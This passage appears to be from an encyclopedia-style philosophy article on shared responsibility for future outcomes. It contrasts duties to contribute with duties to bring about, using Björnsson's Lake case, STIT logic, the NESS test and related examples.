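# Shared responsibility for future outcomes: the duty to contribute and the duty to bring about

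## What does it mean to share responsibility for something that has not happened yet?

Several people or organisations can be responsible together for a future outcome, such as the recovery of a fishery or the safe introduction of a new technology. Moral philosophers call this shared, joint or collective responsibility, and they often begin with small invented examples. One comes from Gunnar Björnsson's *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014). Alice, Bertha and Claudia live some distance apart around Forest Lake. All three paint their boats using a solvent that ends up in the lake. They have just learned, and could not have known before, that the solvent is killing the fish. Each could dispose of her solvent safely with little trouble. The fish will survive if at least two of them do so, but otherwise they will die.

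Björnsson calls this case The Lake, and he expects many readers to think that the three have an obligation to save the fish. They can do it, after all, and if the fish die, it will be because at least two of them did not care enough. They might owe the survival of the fish, or each might owe only her own restraint, which everyone may hope will save the fish.

It matters which answer is right when some of the three do nothing. Suppose Alice gets rid of her solvent safely while the other two carry on as before, and the fish die. If each had only a duty of restraint, Alice has fulfilled hers. If the three together had a duty to ensure that the fish survived, they have failed, despite Alice's good conduct. Agents fulfil a duty to bring about an outcome only if the outcome occurs through them. A duty to contribute is a duty to do something of a kind that helps towards the outcome, and an agent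 can fulfil it even if the outcome does not occur. Björnsson distinguishes the two from the start, noting that Alice may be obliged to give up the solvent even when her neighbours' conduct has made it impossible for her to save the fish.

Björnsson calls The Lake a toy example, but people make claims of the same form all the time. They say that citizens have a responsibility to vote bad politicians out of office, or that rich nations have an obligation to stop catastrophic climate change. Björnsson's later chapter, *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, adds the case of divorced parents whose child thinks they had an obligation to stay on reasonable terms, which neither parent could have managed alone. A sceptic can reply to each of these claims that the people involved are obliged only to contribute, not to bring about the outcome. Björnsson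 mentions this reply in the case of voters, who perhaps have no obligation to get anyone out of office and need only express their own preferences or their idea of a good society.

### Responsibility before and after the event

A ship's captain is responsible for the safety of the ship. If the ship sinks, people will also hold the captain responsible for the wreck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* uses this example to connect two senses of the word. Prospective responsibility, which many writers call forward-looking, is a duty concerning what is still to happen. Retrospective responsibility is responsibility for what has already happened, and it can make an agent open to blame or praise. Björnsson and his co-author Bengt Brülde list several other senses, including two that have little bearing on The Lake: the purely causal sense, in which an infection is responsible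 for a patient's symptoms, and the sense in which a responsible person is a reliable one.

Most philosophical work on groups concerns retrospective responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005). Anne Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, complains that the debate often fails to distinguish it from prospective responsibility. The distinction matters because the two have different grounds. Calling a company retrospectively responsible for a spill usually means, among other things, that it caused the spill. Calling it prospectively responsible for clean water means that it should now be doing something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this doesn't require any claim about what the company caused.

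An agent can acquire a duty about the future without having done anything wrong. Björnsson and Brülde, in *Normative responsibilities*, give the case of someone who is the only person able to save a drowning child. That person has a duty to help even if they had no part in the child's falling in. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), similarly argues that ordinary people who buy clothes made in sweatshops share a responsibility for changing conditions there, since their purchases help to keep the system going. She does not think they are to blame for those conditions. The same is true in the Lake. Alice, Bertha and Claudia could not have known what the solvent was doing, so it would be harsh to blame them for the fish that have already died. Their duty, whatever its content, begins when they learn of the harm.

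The link from an unmet duty to later blame is firmer than the reverse. Björnsson even builds it into the notion of obligation at issue, so that someone who does not fulfil an obligation is blameworthy for that.

### Responsibility, duty and obligation

Writers disagree on whether "responsibility", "duty" and "obligation" mean the same thing. Schwenkenbecher uses "duty", "obligation" and "forward-looking responsibility" as synonyms, in a wide sense that covers outcomes as well as particular actions. In everyday speech, too, a person's responsibilities are often just their duties, such as sorting the rubbish or looking after the baby.

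Young distinguishes responsibilities from duties. She takes from Joel Feinberg the idea that people must carry out their responsibilities but can use their own judgement about how. She takes from Robert Goodin the idea that responsibilities concern outcomes, while duties prescribe actions. On this view, someone can follow every applicable rule and still fall short of a responsibility because the result was feasible but did not come about. Goodin (2010), in *Responsibilities*, places duties within deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules, and what he calls task responsibilities within consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by results.

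Young and Goodin have noticed a real difference in how people use the words, but that difference shouldn't settle the case of the lake. If duties by definition concerned only actions, no one could have a duty to save the fish, and a definition would have settled a moral question. Ordinary usage doesn't support so strict a definition either, since many familiar duties are duties to achieve something. Robert Merrihew Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, points out that parents of young children have to make sure the children actually get fed, which is more than trying to feed them. Promises are often similar. People usually promise to be somewhere at a certain time, not merely to try, because others need to count on them. Adams holds that someone who offers only to do his best is making half a promise at most.

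Adams's main example is a building contractor, Ed, who signs a contract to finish a college dormitory by August 15. The contract specifies the outcome in great detail but leaves most of the actions up to Ed, who picks the subcontractors and schedules the deliveries. This is an obligation by any normal standard, yet it has both features that Young reserves for responsibilities.

A person can also be responsible for an outcome and, on a given day, owe only an effort, as Björnsson and Brülde explain. They take a responsibility to be a requirement to care about how well something goes, where caring means being ready to notice what matters to it and to act accordingly. What this demands varies with the circumstances. Parents are responsible for a child's health, but they do not fail in that responsibility whenever the child falls ill, since they may have had no way to prevent the illness. The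 responsible person must achieve a result if proper care would ensure it, but owes only an attempt if proper care would ensure no more than that. Schwenkenbecher's wide usage therefore seems safer, provided that one always says what the duty requires.

### Who holds the duty

Suppose someone does have a duty to save the fish. Each person might have the duty separately, so that Alice has her own and so do the other two. Or the three of them might have it as a group. But there are very different sorts of group, and what a group can owe depends a good deal on which sort it is.

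A group agent is an organised body that can decide and act as one. Schwenkenbecher, following the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, holds that such a body must form something like beliefs and goals, be rational, and act in the world, and must do all this reliably. Governments, armies and business corporations meet these conditions. On this view, a company can have a duty much as a person can, without everyone who works there automatically having it too.

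An unorganised group has no common procedure for making decisions. Schwenkenbecher's examples include people in a supermarket queue and people sharing a lift. Such people can still achieve a great deal together. In one of her cases, five strangers come upon a car crash in which the driver will die without immediate help, and none of them can save him alone. Two of them secure the road, a third calls the police and an ambulance, and the other two pull the driver out and give first aid. They act together, sharing a goal and relying on one another. But they do not become a new agent, because they have no constitution and will disperse once the ambulance has left.

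The three around the lake are an even looser group, since nothing in the description suggests that they have ever spoken to one another. There is no group agent to hold the duty, though there might be one if they founded a lake association with votes and binding rules.

Philosophers disagree about who holds the duty in groups like this. Schwenkenbecher accepts that only agents can hold duties, and concludes that the five strangers hold theirs jointly, as individuals, while the group itself holds none. Others think that an unorganised group can itself have a duty, as *How Might Collective Duties be Grounded in Individual Duties?* (2024) records. In *Group Duties Without Decision-Making Procedures*, a reply to Stephanie Collins, Björnsson defends shared duties against her stricter view. He reports her as holding that only groups able to make decisions can bear duties, and that talk of any other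 group's duty really refers to its members' duties to take steps that respond to one another. The dispute matters because, on a view like Collins's, it may be that nobody has a duty to bring about the survival of the fish.

### Shared and parallel duties

Two people can have duties with the same aim and still not share a duty. In Björnsson's second example, Joe has promised Eve that someone will meet her at the station, and Jill has independently promised Adam that someone will meet Eve there. Each has an obligation to ensure that someone meets Eve, but Joe can fail in his obligation while Jill fulfils hers.

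Parallel duties are separate duties with the same aim, each held by one agent, so one agent can fail in a duty even when the aim is achieved. If Joe and Jill each promise to ensure that someone meets Eve at the station, and Joe forgets but Jill goes, then what Joe promised has come true. Joe has still failed in his duty, because he did nothing to ensure it and Eve was met only because Jill had also promised. A shared duty is a single duty that several agents hold together, and they fulfil it or fail in it together.

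The same contrast applies to the lake example. Suppose Alice and Bertha stop polluting, Claudia carries on, and the fish survive. If the three had parallel duties to stop, Alice and Bertha have fulfilled theirs and Claudia has not. If they shared a duty to save the fish, the three have together fulfilled that single duty, even if Claudia deserves little credit. Nothing so far rules out their having had both kinds of duty.

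People can share a duty even when one of them could fulfil it alone. If Joe and Jill had made Eve a single joint promise, they would presumably share the duty to keep it, although either could drive to the station without the other. The sharers can also have unequal parts. Björnsson and Brülde describe a couple, Alex and Billy, who adopt a child on the understanding that Billy will do most of the caring and that Alex, who has other projects, will step in if necessary. They are jointly responsible for the child's welfare, but Alex owes more limited care, some of it only if Billy cannot or does not cope.

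In larger cases it can be hard to tell whether people share a duty to bring about an outcome or a duty to contribute to it. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes the responsibility for sweatshops as essentially shared. Each participant is personally but only partly responsible for the outcome, because no one produces it alone and no one can isolate the effect of a single person's conduct. The aim is to change working conditions, but a single shopper who refuses to buy the clothes will not change the factories, so Young asks each shopper to join with others and persuade them to act. A shopper could do all of that and see no improvement, so although Young writes in terms of outcomes, the demand on the individual looks much more like a demand to contribute.

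### "Ought" implies "can"

Many of these disagreements stem from the principle that "ought" implies "can", which most moral philosophers accept in some form. It means that an agent has a duty to do something only if the agent is able to do it. Ordinary talk allows exceptions, as when people say that a man had an obligation to keep a promise that, through no fault of his own, he could not keep. Björnsson sets that kind of obligation aside because failing to meet it does not make anyone blameworthy.

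Being unable is also different from being unwilling. Rich countries do not escape an obligation to stop climate change merely because they do not want to stop it. But the unwillingness of others can leave an agent unable to bring about an outcome. In Björnsson's example, Sweden cannot stop catastrophic climate change if the other rich countries refuse to act, however willing it is.

The principle causes trouble in the lake case. Alice cannot save the fish if neither of her neighbours will stop polluting, and if both will, the fish survive whatever she does. The same is true of Bertha and Claudia. Since the three do not together form an agent, no one seems to have a duty to save the fish, although together they could easily do so.

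## How does contributing to an outcome differ from bringing it about?

Any two of the three neighbours can save the fish. If Alice and Bertha get rid of their solvent safely, the fish survive whether or not Claudia does the same. In general, a set of agents can ensure an outcome if some combination of their actions produces it whatever everyone else does. Alice alone cannot ensure that the fish survive, since they will die if Bertha and Claudia both dump their solvent.

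Contributing to an outcome takes less than bringing it about. An agent contributes if its action belongs to a minimal sufficient set, a set of actions that together suffice for the outcome but would not suffice if any one were missing. When all three neighbours stop polluting, the actions of each pair form such a set. Each neighbour belongs to two pairs, so she has contributed to the survival even though she could not have ensured it.

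The idea of ensuring comes from the logic of agency, and the idea of a minimal sufficient set comes from legal and philosophical work on causation.

### Seeing to it that the fish survive

Logicians represent ensuring with an operator read as "sees to it that", or STIT. The theory grew out of articles by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, according to *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022). In this theory, each agent's choice rules out some of the ways things could go at a given moment. In the Lake case, things could go eight ways, because each of the three agents either stops or carries on. If Alice stops, four possibilities remain, and the fish die in one of them, so she has not seen to it that they survive. If Bertha also stops, two remain, and the fish survive in both, so Alice and Bertha have together seen to it that the fish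 survive. This matches the definition in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013), on which a group sees to something only if it holds regardless of what the other agents choose.

The standard is so strict that if someone upstream could poison the lake, no pair of neighbours could ensure that the fish survived, even if that person would never do it. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) also allows for situations in which no combination of choices by all the agents would produce the ideal outcome, as might happen if a disease were also killing the fish.

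Being able to ensure something is different from bringing it about. Alice and Bertha have the ability even if they never use it, but an agent brings something about only if it actually happens. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, uses a logic in which this is an axiom. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, add a condition from earlier STIT work, that the outcome could have failed to occur. This rules out bringing about inevitable outcomes such as the sunrise.

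Logicians also distinguish the power to do something from the power to do it knowingly. Before Alice and Bertha heard the news about the solvent, they had what STIT theorists call the causal ability to save the fish, since they could have stopped using the solvent. They lacked the epistemic ability, because they did not know that any of their choices would save the fish.

It is harder to say which group has brought an outcome about. If Alice and Bertha have seen to it that the fish survive, then on most versions of STIT so has any larger group that includes them, such as Alice, Bertha and a stranger on another continent. On some stricter logics, no larger group has done so. This implies that if all three neighbours stop, the three of them have not saved the fish, because two of them are enough. Troquard finds both extremes at odds with common sense and proposes to define what a group does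 in terms of how its members successfully assist one another. On this definition, one agent assists another by bringing it about that the other will succeed if the other tries. Two people lifting a heavy table can each assist the other in this way, though neither lifts it alone. Minimal sufficient sets solve the problem more simply in The Lake, since each of the three neighbours belongs to at least one such set and the stranger belongs to none.

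### The NESS test

The usual legal test of whether something caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. This but-for test fails when there are more causes than necessary. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) imagine three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. It takes two people to lift the trunk, and all three lift. The jogger would still have been freed if any one of them had not helped, so the test wrongly implies that none of them caused the rescue.

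The NESS test solves this problem by asking whether an action was a necessary element of a sufficient set. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that Richard Wright put forward the test under that name in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and by J. L. Mackie. Each walker passes the test because each was necessary to a pair that could lift the trunk. The Lake has the same structure.

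Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the test. The weak version requires only that the action being tested be necessary for the set to be sufficient. The strong version requires this of every member, which excludes irrelevant events such as a child picking up twigs near the accident. The definition of contributing given above uses the strong version, but both versions identify the same contributors. If a set of actions is sufficient only because it includes Alice's, removing the unnecessary members leaves a minimal set that still includes hers. The choice of version matters only for measuring how much each person contributed.

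A more serious complaint is that the test, as lawyers state it, doesn't define "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) presses this point. Parker and colleagues avoid the difficulty, at least in their formal models, by defining contribution in terms of ensuring. An agent *i* contributes to an outcome ω if it belongs to some coalition *J* whose actions guarantee ω, while the actions of the rest of *J* do not:

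∃*J*: *i* ∈ *J* ∧ STIT<sub>*J*</sub> ω ∧ ¬STIT<sub>*J*∖{*i*}</sub> ω

They also prove that whenever an outcome occurs that was not inevitable, at least one agent has contributed to it. However, there may be no individual who ensured it. For example, if the fish survive, someone must have contributed to their survival, even if no one person ensured it.

Contributing to an outcome also differs from making a difference to it. An agent makes a difference if the outcome would have been different had she acted differently. If Alice stops polluting, whether she makes a difference depends on how many of her neighbours also stop.

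| Others who stop | If Alice stops | If Alice carries on | Does her choice make a difference? | Does she contribute to survival by stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fish die | Fish die | No | No |
| One | Fish survive | Fish die | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Fish survive | Fish survive | No | Yes |

### What Alice does to the odds

Alice will not usually know which row of the table applies. Suppose that Bertha and Claudia each stop with probability *p*, independently of each other and of her. If Alice carries on, the fish survive only if both the others stop, which has probability *p*². If she stops, the fish survive unless both the others carry on, so the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.5, her stopping raises the chance of survival from 25% to 75%. When the others are very likely to stop, at *p* = 0.9, it raises the chance from 81% to 99%, and when they are very unlikely to,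 at *p* = 0.1, from 1% to 19%.

The increase is always 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the chance that exactly one of the others stops. It is largest when each of them is equally likely to stop or not, and approaches zero as they become either certain to stop or certain not to.

The increase is 18 percentage points both at *p* = 0.9 and at *p* = 0.1, but Alice's position is very different in the two cases. If she stops when *p* is 0.9, there is a 99% chance that she will have contributed, but most of that chance comes from the case in which both of the others stop too and her choice makes no difference. When *p* is 0.1, the chance is only 19%, but if she does contribute, she will almost certainly have made the difference.

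*A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, by the psychologists David Lagnado and Tobias Gerstenberg, separates these cases with a measure called criticality. An agent's criticality is the increase in the probability of success that their contribution makes, divided by the probability of success with that contribution. Alice's criticality is about 0.95 when *p* is 0.1 and only about 0.18 when *p* is 0.9. Lagnado and Gerstenberg didn't use the plain chance of making a difference because it doesn't always match people's judgments. Suppose Sarah and Jim are voting on a bill, and Sarah thinks Jim is as likely to vote for it as against it. Her vote has an even chance of being decisive whether the bill needs both votes or only one. Yet in experiments with simple two-person cases of this kind, most people judged each person more critical when success needed both.

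Raising the probability of an outcome is not the same as contributing to it. Braham and van Hees cite an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which someone plants unreliable bombs on two aeroplanes and only one goes off. A newspaper runs a headline about an airline bomb disaster. The bomb that failed made that headline more likely but didn't cause it. Alice may be in a similar position. If she stops but the others do not, and the fish die, she has raised their chances of survival without contributing to it.

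### Two meanings of "contribute"

That last result sounds unfair to Alice, and it shows that a duty to contribute could mean two things. "Contribute", like "help", often implies that the outcome occurred, so nobody has contributed to a victory that never came. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, notes that on one prominent account an act does not help to bring about an outcome that never occurs, even if it could have helped when the agent performed it. In this sense, someone can fulfill a duty to contribute to the survival of the fish only if the fish survive. But people also speak of contributing to an appeal that falls short of its target, and mean only that someone gave money.

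Braham and van Hees describe prospective responsibility as an obligation to contribute to some future state of affairs. Combined with their own account of contribution, this would make Alice's duty depend on success. When both neighbours refuse to stop, nothing Alice does can contribute to the survival of the fish, so if "ought" implies "can", she has no duty to contribute. Oddly, her duty would disappear because the others were behaving badly.

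That is a reason to keep the definition on which a duty to contribute requires only the helpful kind of act, which Alice can do whatever the others do. This definition leaves open the separate question of whether she must still do it when she knows that it is hopeless.

Even the success-dependent duty would not be a duty to bring about the outcome. If two neighbours save the fish while the third carries on, the third has contributed nothing in either sense.

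A duty to do the helpful kind of act also differs from a duty to try. If Alice switches to a harmless paint because it is cheaper, she does the helpful act without trying to save anything. If she scatters bread on the water because she believes well-fed fish can resist the solvent, she tries to save them but does nothing useful. Troquard accordingly has separate operators for trying and bringing about, and an agent can try without succeeding.

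Neither trying nor doing the helpful act guarantees success, but a group can succeed if every member follows a suitable rule. Parker and colleagues prove that agents who cannot communicate will reach a goal, whenever it is reachable, if each avoids any plan that might lead them to allow a failure they could have prevented. In The Lake, this rule excludes carrying on, because exactly one of the others might stop, and then Alice could have saved the fish by stopping too. The rule permits stopping, because if the fish die anyway, she could not have saved them by carrying on. So all three stop if they follow the rule. The theorem does not cover cases where some of them ignore it.

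### How much influence does an agent need?

Someone who cannot affect the fish at all has no part in saving them. But requiring each person to make a difference, given what the others actually do, is too strict, because if all three stop, none of them individually makes a difference. Philosophers have therefore looked for a weaker kind of influence.

One suggestion is that a person must be able to facilitate the outcome by making it come sooner or more smoothly. Björnsson rejects this with a variant called Delayed Recovery, in which the fish recover a little more slowly if all three stop polluting than if only two do, because the sudden drop in pollution strains the ecosystem. If all three stop, none of them facilitates the recovery, because each slightly slows it, given that the other two have also stopped. Yet the three still seem obliged to save the fish.

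Björnsson argues against the other extreme, that any causal involvement is enough, by introducing a fourth neighbour, Debra, who has never put solvent in the lake. She could add a harmless chemical that would change exactly how the solvent kills the fish, without making their death any more or less likely. That would involve her in the process, but it hardly makes her one of the people obliged to save the fish.

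Alvin Goldman's analysis of social power, which Björnsson discusses, does better. Roughly, a person has some power over whether an outcome occurs if they belong to a group that can settle the matter at will, but could not do so without them. A group can settle the matter if the outcome would occur if all its members wanted it and would not occur if they all wanted the opposite. Alice and Bertha form such a group. If both want the fish to live, they can stop, and if both want the fish dead, they can carry on. Claudia's choice makes no difference in either case. The group of three could settle the matter without Alice, but Bertha alone could not, and being indispensable to one group is enough. Debra is not indispensable to any. The same reasoning explains why an eligible voter has some power over an election decided by a landslide, while someone without a vote has none.

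Goldman's analysis is close to the NESS test, but it concerns what people could do rather than what they have done. Both have difficulty with vague outcomes. Björnsson's example is a city with a limited water supply, whose inhabitants seem obligated not to cause a severe shortage. There may be no exact quantity at which a shortage becomes severe. If so, one more person's restraint would never turn a severe shortage into a milder one, whatever the others chose. Nobody is then indispensable to any group, and no set of restrained households is minimal, because removing one household would never change the result. Taken literally, the definition of contributing would imply that nobody contributes to avoiding the shortage.

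Officials could avoid this problem by picking a precise figure, such as a reservoir level, and applying the definition to it. But the inhabitants' obligation presumably existed before anyone chose a figure. Some philosophers reply that there must be a sharp boundary somewhere, even if nobody knows where. Björnsson argues that people don't rely on such a boundary when they think of the inhabitants as sharing an obligation.

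### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky has tried to explain how someone can help in such cases. She and her critics most often discuss Derek Parfit's Drops of Water, which *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) retells. Ten thousand people in a desert are suffering from thirst, and another ten thousand nearby each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the thirsty. If most of them do, they will relieve the suffering. But each pint gives each thirsty person only one extra drop, which seems too little to affect how anyone feels.

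Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that adding one's own pint seems pointless because people assume that an act can make progress towards an outcome only if it makes a difference to it. She thinks many voters already reject this assumption without noticing. They regard their vote as a small step towards getting their candidate elected, and do not imagine that it will decide the result.

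Not every causal contribution counts as helping. On Nefsky's test, which Fanciullo sets out in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, an act that could be part of what causes an outcome could help if, when the agent acts, the outcome might still occur but might also fail to occur at least partly because too few people act that way. Nefsky's example of a useless contribution is a driver who pays a parking meter for the evening, when parking is free. The police see time on the meter and issue no ticket, so the payment is part of the cause, but the driver was never at risk of a ticket for not paying.

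Nefsky's view and the NESS test give different answers in one version of The Lake. Suppose Bertha and Claudia have already destroyed their solvent and cannot get any more. If Alice now stops too, her action belongs to two minimal sufficient sets, so it passes the NESS test. On Nefsky's view, her stopping is superfluous because the fish were already safe. On the same view, her stopping could help if all three were still deciding, even if it later turned out that the other two would have been enough.

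Nefsky accepts that people may have other reasons to add their pints, such as solidarity, but doubts that these can replace the instrumental one. Someone who only wanted to show support for the thirsty could keep the water and hold up a banner. She also argues that because no single act makes a difference, the duty is what Kant called an imperfect one. Someone who ought to help limit climate change must refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but not on every possible occasion, and whether they have done so can only be judged from their choices over a long period.

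Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's test lets in plainly useless acts. Suppose the only other source of water is a machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. The suffering might be relieved, and it might continue for lack of water, so the test seems to imply that adding your pint could help. Fanciullo suspects that most people would see no point in adding it. Nefsky could reply that her test concerns a lack of acts, and a machine does not act. But suppose 9,999 machines replace the human donors, each holding one pint and as likely to release it as a donor would be. It would be strange if this change removed your reason to add your own pint. Action as such does not seem to be what matters either. In another case, the other people refuse to give but may slip on a wet floor and spill their water into the cart. Those spills are acts of a sort, but Fanciullo suspects that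 what matters is whether the others are willing to contribute.

Another possible reason the single machine seems different is the range of totals it allows. With 9,999 separate machines, as with 9,999 people, the cart could end up holding almost any amount, including amounts at which it is unclear whether there is enough. With one machine, it will hold almost all the water or almost none, and an extra pint makes no difference in either case. Nefsky could amend her test to require that the total might be one of the unclear amounts. But it is hard to say why that should matter unless a pint is more likely to make a difference at those amounts, and her account was meant to avoid relying on the likelihood of making a difference.

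## Can several agents share a duty to bring about what none can bring about alone?

If Alice, Bertha and Claudia have a duty to save the fish, they have it even though none of them could fulfil it alone and the three together are not an agent. To explain how this is possible, Björnsson asks what it takes for a single agent to have a moral obligation, and then argues that nothing in the answer restricts obligations to single agents.

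On his analysis, someone has an obligation to do something if, and only if, the moral sensitivity we can reasonably require of them would ensure, in normal ways, that they do it. Moral sensitivity here is close to what Björnsson and Brülde call caring, and it need not involve thinking about obligations. For example, someone rushing round a corner to catch a train has an obligation not to shove people in the way, and a decent person would dodge them without having time to think about it.

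The word "ensure" is there because, as with responsibilities, a mere chance of success supports at most an obligation to try. The words "in normal ways" rule out flukes. Suppose Dr Albert blamelessly but wrongly believes that certain medical advice would relieve a former patient's terrible pain. If she cared as she should, she would walk over to the ward to deliver it. The patient would ring while she was out, and a colleague would answer and give the right advice. If she stays at her desk, she will take the call herself and give the wrong advice. Her caring would end the pain, but only by luck. If she stays and the patient suffers, she is not to blame for the pain, so Björnsson concludes that she had no obligation to end it.

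### From one agent to several

The same test can be applied to the three neighbours instead of a single agent. If all three cared about the fish as much as one can reasonably require, the fish would presumably survive, in a normal way, because each neighbour would get rid of her solvent safely. So the three have an obligation to save the fish.

Björnsson argues that the three women can care individually, without a group mind. This is his reply to the objection that a trio cannot care about anything. They do not need a common plan either, since people mostly fulfil their most serious obligations, such as those not to kill or steal, without planning to. Individuals' attitudes also often explain outcomes that depend on many people. For example, an ecosystem survives if enough people treat it well, and a candidate wins if enough people vote for them. So the ability to save the fish belongs to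 the three women together, but only the individuals have to be moral agents.

Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations* later extended the definition to cover several individuals as well as one. One or more individuals have an obligation to do something if their doing it is morally important and their all caring appropriately would ensure it in a normal way. In his example, some teenagers have chased a cat up a tree, and it takes two people to put up the ladder. A teenager whose friends all refuse to help cannot get the cat down, but she may still share an obligation with them to do so. A teenager who is there alone has no such obligation.

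The analysis also determines who belongs to the group. Debra, who could alter the chemistry of the fishes' death but not prevent it, is not a member, because her caring would do nothing to reduce the pollution. The analysis applies to the city's water shortage as well. The households can share a duty to prevent a severe shortage even if no single household could make the difference, as long as there would be no such shortage if they all cared.

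Shared duties are harder to explain in very large groups. If one person's emissions make almost no difference to the climate, it is unclear why a caring person would reduce them. And if caring people would not act, their caring would not ensure anything. Björnsson answers that caring people want to improve the expected outcome, even slightly. He does not think they should want simply to be among the contributors. In one of his examples, two people are struggling to rescue a drowning man, and a weak swimmer could join them without improving the odds. The weak swimmer could instead make things a little easier for another man, who is about to reach the shore safely anyway. Even this small kindness seems a better use of the time. So a shared duty to limit climate change depends on enough people being able to do something whose expected benefit justifies the trouble.

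### Fulfilling the duty without acting together

Björnsson argues that a shared duty need not be a duty to act together, using a variation called Coinciding Clean Hands. Each neighbour believes that the fish will die whatever she does, but decides that she no longer wants any part in killing them. All three stop polluting, and the fish survive. None of them meant to act with the others, yet they have saved the fish, and nobody can blame them for failing to save them.

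One could object that they removed the need for their duty rather than fulfilling it. Björnsson thinks this sets the standard too high, since hardly anyone fulfils the duty not to kill by deliberate effort either. It is also no accident that the fish survived, because people who independently give up a practice that is harmful only when common often prevent the harm.

Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, is more demanding. Aas sees no reason to say that people have a duty as a group, rather than a pattern of individual duties, if they could never be disposed to do their parts on the understanding that the others would do theirs. But this does not exclude the neighbours, who could have had that disposition even though they acted for other reasons.

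### When no member has a duty to contribute

In another variation, Known Reluctance, each neighbour knows that the other two refuse to stop polluting, so Alice would go to some trouble for nothing if she stopped. Björnsson then adds that a small drop in pollution would stress the fish and kill them sooner, and that everyone knows this too. In this version, Known Reluctance and Hastened Demise, Alice, Bertha and Claudia each seem to have a reason not to stop, and perhaps even a duty not to. Björnsson holds that the three still have a duty to save the fish, though none of them has a duty to contribute.

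A well-known case from the philosopher David Estlund has the same structure. A patient will die painlessly unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches up the wound. If Slice operates and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both doctors are going golfing, and each will go whatever the other does. Slice clearly should not operate, since Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch will have no wound to stitch. Each seems right not to do his part, but the patient dies even though the two doctors could easily have saved him.

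On Björnsson's analysis, it can be true that Slice and Patch ought to save the patient even though neither ought to do his part. We have to take Patch's absence as given when working out what Slice ought to do, but when working out what the two ought to do together, we suppose that both care properly about the patient, in which case neither goes golfing. Similarly, if all three people at the lake cared, each would realise, or at least think it possible, that the others were willing to stop. If their actual unwillingness cancelled the shared duty, people could escape any such duty by all being sufficiently selfish.

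People who care may still wrongly believe that their neighbours do not. If all three would have been pessimistic about one another even if they had cared, their caring would not have ensured that the fish survived, and the analysis implies that they had no duty to save them. Björnsson thinks such situations are uncommon because of a principle he calls Signal Willingness. Suppose the members of a group would be more likely to achieve some important end if they knew how far the others had the moral sensitivity one can reasonably require of them. Then each has a pro tanto obligation (one that other considerations can outweigh) to let the others know that she is ready to contribute. She could make an explicit offer or a modest first contribution. A caring Alice would therefore tell her neighbours that she was willing to stop, and they would tell her the same.

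The principle makes it rare for a group to fail because of pessimism when everyone in it cares. It does not make Known Reluctance itself any rarer, since people who do not care may not signal anything.

It still seems that Slice and Patch have each done something wrong, and Aas offers an account of what it is. When a towing company has promised to remove a car, the driver has no duty to hitch it up if the owner has not provided anywhere to take it. But if each employee had to act only when the others did, a company full of idlers would have no duties at all. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith proposes that each member must either do their part or reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. Aas objects with the example of the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards, who can kill him only by acting together but cannot safely conspire. No guard has to start an attempt that might fail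 horribly, and none can reasonably conclude that the others would not join in, since they seem honourable. Yet Aas thinks the bodyguards as a group ought to kill Caligula.

Suppose that some of the guards would lose their nerve. All of them have the same reasonable beliefs and none of them acts, but those who were ready to act have done all they owed, while the rest have not. Aas concludes that each member of the group has a duty to be prepared to do their part if they become sufficiently certain that enough others will do theirs. Slice does not have to operate, but he does have to be ready to operate if Patch will stitch, and he fails in this duty because he would go golfing regardless. This is compatible with Björnsson's claim about Known Reluctance, because someone can be ready to contribute without contributing.

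### Which duty explains which?

In *Collective Obligations*, Bill Wringe argues that a shared duty can explain the duties of individuals. In his example, two people share an office whose roof is starting to collapse, and they need to email the person responsible. One can describe the damage but cannot use email, while the other is good with computers but knows nothing about roofs. Wringe thinks that together they have a duty to get the message through before a passer-by is hurt, and that this is why the first ought to dictate the message and the second ought to type and send it.

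If the roof expert and the typist swapped skills, their individual duties would swap too, but they would still have the same duty together. Since the shared duty can exist without either division of the work, Wringe takes it to be more basic and to explain, together with the facts about who can do what, why each person has their individual duty. Some philosophers start instead from a basic duty on each individual to cooperate, and would not accept this order of explanation.

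The two people in the office are not a group agent, but Wringe does not think they need to be. If "ought" implies "can", whoever has a duty must be capable of acting, and these two could become an agent by organising themselves. This still excludes some groups. As a doubtful case, he gives the group made up of the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, the footballer Zinedine Zidane and Wringe's seven-year-old son.

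Wringe links the shared duty to individual duties through a principle. Under this principle, a member has a pro tanto duty to do their part if (1) the others are likely to do theirs, or would be if the member acted, and (2) the member's action does not make success less likely. The first condition fails in Known Reluctance, so the principle gives Alice no duty to stop in that case.

### Reasoning as "we"

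The next two accounts concern how the people involved think about their situation. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, discusses cases of joint necessity, in which no one can produce the outcome alone. In strict joint necessity, every available helper is needed, as when a hiker is trapped under a tree and the only two people nearby must lift it together. In wide joint necessity, there are more helpers than the task requires. Examples include The Lake and a 2014 incident in Perth, Australia, in which dozens of commuters tilted a train to free a man trapped against the platform.

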